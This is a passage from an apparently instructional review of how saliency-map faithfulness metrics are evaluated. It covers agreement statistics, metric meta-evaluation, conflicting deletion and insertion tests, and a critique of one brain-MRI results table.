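These scores still measure how the network responds to altered images, not what a person learns from the map. A study with participants could follow the same principle. Participants who want to know why the network chose "sports car" over "convertible" would see maps made for that comparison, then predict which label the network will choose for new photographs. One control group would see the same training examples and outputs without maps, and another would see them with control maps.

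## Combining tests and reading a results table

Different tests often rank the methods differently, as when Grad-CAM and Score-CAM changed places after the user's question changed. To decide which result to trust, an evaluator needs to know how reliable and valid each test is. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Researchers can check reliability on any network, but they can check validity directly only where they know the right map, as with planted clues.

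### Whether images agree on the best method

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by a metric's scores, and measured how far the raters agreed. The statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is

`α = 1 − D_o / D_e`

where `D_o` is the disagreement between the images' rankings and `D_e` is the disagreement expected by chance. If every image gives the same ranking, α is 1. If the rankings are random, it is about 0.

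The researchers used one small network, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, four pixel-level methods and an edge detector as a control. They tested no class activation maps. Two of the metrics replace up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels and average the fall in confidence. The third replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the falls with the map's values. These are the values of α:

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
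|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat α values below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value here is well below that. In the simple case of two methods and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the more successful method wins. An α of 0.65 then means that method wins on 90% of images, 0.48 means 85%, and 0.04 means 60%.

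A method that wins on 60% of images could easily lose on the next one, but it would almost certainly win on most of 1,000 new images. Low agreement across images therefore weakens conclusions about single maps more than conclusions about averages.

The averages also had problems. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked best if they were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP ranked best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, both replacements gave the same ranking, but it was the opposite of the ranking in the other test. The edge detector, which ignores the network, ranked first. Its lowest values fall on flat areas of colour, where replacing pixels removes little information.

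Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the two removal tests image by image, and for SHAP the correlation was 0.77. A good map should cause a large fall in the model's confidence in one test and a small fall in the other, so this positive correlation means that maps that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. This is probably because removing any pixels from some images lowers the model's confidence a lot.

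### Resistance to noise and reaction to disruption

A metric can be consistent because it hardly responds to anything. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) therefore test metrics for both consistency and responsiveness. Their program, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. A metric's scores should hardly move when the noise is minor and leaves the predicted class unchanged, but they should get worse when the noise is disruptive and changes the class.

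The overall result is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- after minor noise, the p-value of a test comparing the old and new scores, which is low if the scores have clearly shifted
- after disruption, 1 minus that p-value
- after minor noise, the share of methods that keep their rank
- after disruption, the share of scores that get worse

The table shows results for five metrics on ImageNet, with three pixel-gradient methods. The values in rows marked "calculated" follow from the definitions and serve as reference points for reading the other scores.

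| Metric | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Flawless metric (calculated) | about 0.88 |
| Pixel-flipping, a form of deletion | 0.698 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.697 |
| Energy share | 0.580 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 |
| Metric that always returns the same number (calculated) | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 |
| Metric that returns random numbers (calculated) | about 0.46 |

A perfect metric scores only about 0.88 because p-values average about 0.5 when nothing has really changed. A metric that returned random numbers would score about 0.5, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5 on the four parts. Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of pixels and correlates the resulting drops in output with the map's values. It scored 0.52, 0.55, 0.34 and 0.47 in one of the two noise tests, which makes it almost indistinguishable from a random number generator on single images.

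The pointing game kept its rankings under minor noise but rarely reacted to disruption. Its scores got worse in 20% of cases in one test and 3% in the other. This is partly because it records only hits and misses, so a map that already missed can't score worse after the disruption.

A high score does not prove that a metric is valid. A metric that ignored the map and returned the network's confidence in its original answer would score close to the maximum, because minor noise would barely change that confidence and disruption would lower it. Hedström and colleagues say that the program measures only reliability. They included Grad-CAM in their experiments on small images of digits and clothes, but not in those on ImageNet.

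### Agreement in newer studies

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, compare the insertion and deletion rankings from three earlier studies, each covering a VGG and a ResNet. The order of the methods changes between studies and between networks. Score-CAM does better than most, which they attribute to its not using gradients. It may also do well because it resembles the insertion test. Manna and Sett (2024) warn about this kind of bias in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*.

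*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement. It applied 13 attribution methods to four document-processing transformers, using eight datasets, and correlated the rankings from different faithfulness metrics. Five metrics agreed strongly, among them a deletion score and Faithfulness Correlation. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, correlated with the others at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two more, Infidelity and Monotonicity, agreed with none of them.

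Faithfulness Correlation did well in DocXEval, although it looked like random numbers in MetaQuantus. The results may differ because MetaQuantus compares three similar methods image by image, while DocXEval averages over a dataset before ranking 13 quite different methods. Averaging can reveal a signal too weak to see in one image.

None of the 13 methods was a class activation map, and the models' inputs were mostly words, so the correlations may not hold for image networks. Monotonicity will probably fail there too, because it gives 1 if the curve never moves in the wrong direction and 0 otherwise. In this study it was 0 most of the time. If each of 100 steps had an independent 99% chance of going the right way, only 37% of curves would score 1, and at 95% per step, fewer than 1% would.

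The strong agreement also calls for some caution, because all the metrics that replace features used the same replacement values and could share the same bias. Occlusion, which ranked best for faithfulness, also makes its maps by replacing features with those values.

### Faulty metrics or different questions

Two metrics may disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Calling a map "faithful" doesn't specify what the map is supposed to show about the network, which altered inputs are relevant to testing this, or how to combine the results. Two metrics can differ on these points without either being faulty.

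In an invented example, a network classifies a photograph of two swans with a confidence of 0.90. Map A highlights one whole swan, and map B highlights only both swans' heads.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with only the highlighted region visible | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Confidence with the highlighted region removed | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fall when the rest is hidden (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
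| Fall when the region is removed (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Both measurements are sound. Map A is better at showing which parts of the image are enough for the model's answer, while map B is better at showing which parts the answer depends on.

Repeating each test can help distinguish the two explanations. If a metric's ranking changes with a new sample of images, another random draw or an equally reasonable replacement value, its disagreement with other metrics is little evidence that they measure different things. If both rankings are stable but differ from each other, the metrics may be measuring different things. A constant bias could also produce this result, though, as the edge detector's repeated success shows.

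A stronger check uses images with known evidence. If a network relies on a single planted mark, that mark is both sufficient and necessary for the answer, so a map that covers exactly the mark should score best on both tests. If another map scores better on one test, that test is faulty, at least with its current settings. The evaluator can then add a second mark that is also sufficient on its own. If the tests agree when there is one mark and disagree only when there are two, they are measuring different things.

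### A procedure for evaluators

1. Write down the question before choosing a metric. "Where is the tumour?", "What is enough for this answer?" and "What does the answer depend on?" call for different tests.
2. Choose a test that isolates that question, and check that it doesn't resemble the way one of the methods makes its maps.
3. To compare methods, keep the network, images, class and exact layer fixed. To make a claim about methods in general, cross them with several networks and sets of images.
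4. Score control maps and a random order on every test. For pixel removal, include random patches as well as scattered pixels, since their effects differ.
5. Repeat the test with at least two replacement values. Saifullah and colleagues choose theirs by replacing random features and keeping the value that harms the model's performance least. This helps to avoid strange inputs, but a replacement can also look harmless because it leaves information behind.
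6. Report an interval for the difference between methods on the same images, resampling by patient if there are several images of each. Report the spread over separately trained networks as well.
7. Publish the results of all the tests, including the ones that disagree.

The random order's score belongs in every column of a results table, because a method can clearly beat it on one test but not on another. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by gradients, clearly beat the random order on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.412 against 0.512. On insertion, where higher is better, it scored 0.525 (95% interval 0.486 to 0.564) against 0.505 (0.471 to 0.539), and the intervals overlapped.

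Tomsett and colleagues likewise advise against relying on a single metric. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind the maps.

### Reading one table of brain scan results

*SVD-Fusion CAM* introduces a method in which each activation map's weight varies from cell to cell. The method arranges the gradients in a matrix and keeps only the strongest patterns. The single-layer version uses the deepest convolutional layer, which has an 8 by 8 grid of cells on the brain scans. The multi-scale version averages that map with one from an earlier layer, which has a 30 by 30 grid.

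The researchers tested both on an EfficientNet-B1 that sorts brain MRI slices into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour", with an accuracy of 97.9%. The deletion and insertion tests used 180 images. These are five of the ten rows, with the difference between the two means added in the last column:

| Method | Deletion, mean | Deletion, median | Insertion, mean | Insertion, median | Insertion minus deletion |
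|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale | 0.510 | 0.485 | 0.847 | 0.917 | 0.337 |
| Single-layer | 0.453 | 0.417 | 0.845 | 0.905 | 0.391 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.415 | 0.840 | 0.895 | 0.398 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.409 | 0.823 | 0.893 | 0.357 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.556 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.742 | 0.150 |

Better maps have lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores. The multi-scale version scores 0.025 better than Grad-CAM on mean insertion and 0.045 worse on mean deletion, and the medians show the same pattern. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area puts it behind Grad-CAM overall, but this difference is a fair summary only if both tests used the same replacement value.

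The single-layer version accounts for most of the insertion gain, beating Grad-CAM by 0.022. Adding the second layer improves insertion by less than 0.003 and worsens deletion by 0.057. It is unclear whether the single-layer version beats Grad-CAM on deletion, because its mean is better but its median is worse.

The table gives no intervals, but the text reports paired tests for insertion. The multi-scale version's lead was significant against every earlier method except HiResCAM, where it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper reports no such test for deletion on the scans, where the multi-scale version did worse.

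### Which comparisons the table leaves out

Some of the lead over Grad-CAM may come from the layer where the researchers took the maps. All the single-layer maps come from the output of the last convolution, before the activation function. According to the paper, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the paper's own weighting produce the same map at a layer that feeds directly into pooling. If this classifier keeps the usual EfficientNet ending, taking the maps one step later would have made all three identical.

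The multi-scale version also changes both the weighting and the layers. For localisation, the paper separates their effects by applying the same fusion to SVD-Grad-CAM, which gives each channel a single weight. Fusion lowered that method's pointing-game score from 20.5% to 18.7%, but raised the new weighting's score from 25.8% to 43.3%. The paper has no such control for deletion and insertion.

The table also has no random-order baseline, so an insertion score of 0.85 is hard to interpret. In the leaf-disease study *AgroVisNet*, random insertion scored 0.902. Eigen-CAM's low scores show that these tests can separate some maps, but the table doesn't show how much better than chance the leading maps are.

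The researchers attribute the worse deletion score to the test itself. They argue that when a map is finely structured, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the picture less coherently than removing one compact region. They add that altered MRI scans are especially unlike the training images, so they give more weight to insertion.

This explanation is possible, but *endoExplain* found the opposite pattern, with scattered random pixels doing more damage than the compact regions of any map. Insertion also shows the network strange images, particularly in its early steps, so strangeness alone is no reason to trust insertion more than deletion. The multi-scale map may have a sharp peak that covers enough evidence for the network's answer but leaves out other evidence that would also be enough. It would then score well on insertion and poorly on deletion even if both tests worked properly.

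On the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC, the multi-scale version beat Grad-CAM on both tests, by 0.848 to 0.837 on insertion and 0.349 to 0.361 on deletion. HiResCAM had better mean scores than either method on both tests. The multi-scale version therefore does not always lose to Grad-CAM on deletion, but the VOC experiment differs from the one on scans in its network, objects and fusion settings, as well as in how natural the altered images look.

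The table supports the paper's narrower claim that, on these scans, the method is at least as faithful under insertion as the best earlier gradient method. It doesn't support a general claim that the multi-scale map is more faithful than Grad-CAM's. The evidence for fusion comes from localisation, where the fused map's peak fell on the tumour far more often. The map also depends on the classifier's weights. After the researchers randomised the final layer, the new map's rank correlation with the original was 0.28, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 1.00 for Eigen-CAM.

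Adding rows for random pixels and random patches would show how far each map scores above chance. A row for Grad-CAM taken just before pooling would show whether the lead depends on the layer, and one for a fused Grad-CAM would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the fusion. The paper says only that deleted pixels are replaced with a constant or blurred substitute, so the evaluator should run deletion with both. If the loss on deletion disappears with one of them, the paper's explanation becomes more plausible. If it persists with both and across several retrained networks, the map itself is probably the cause.
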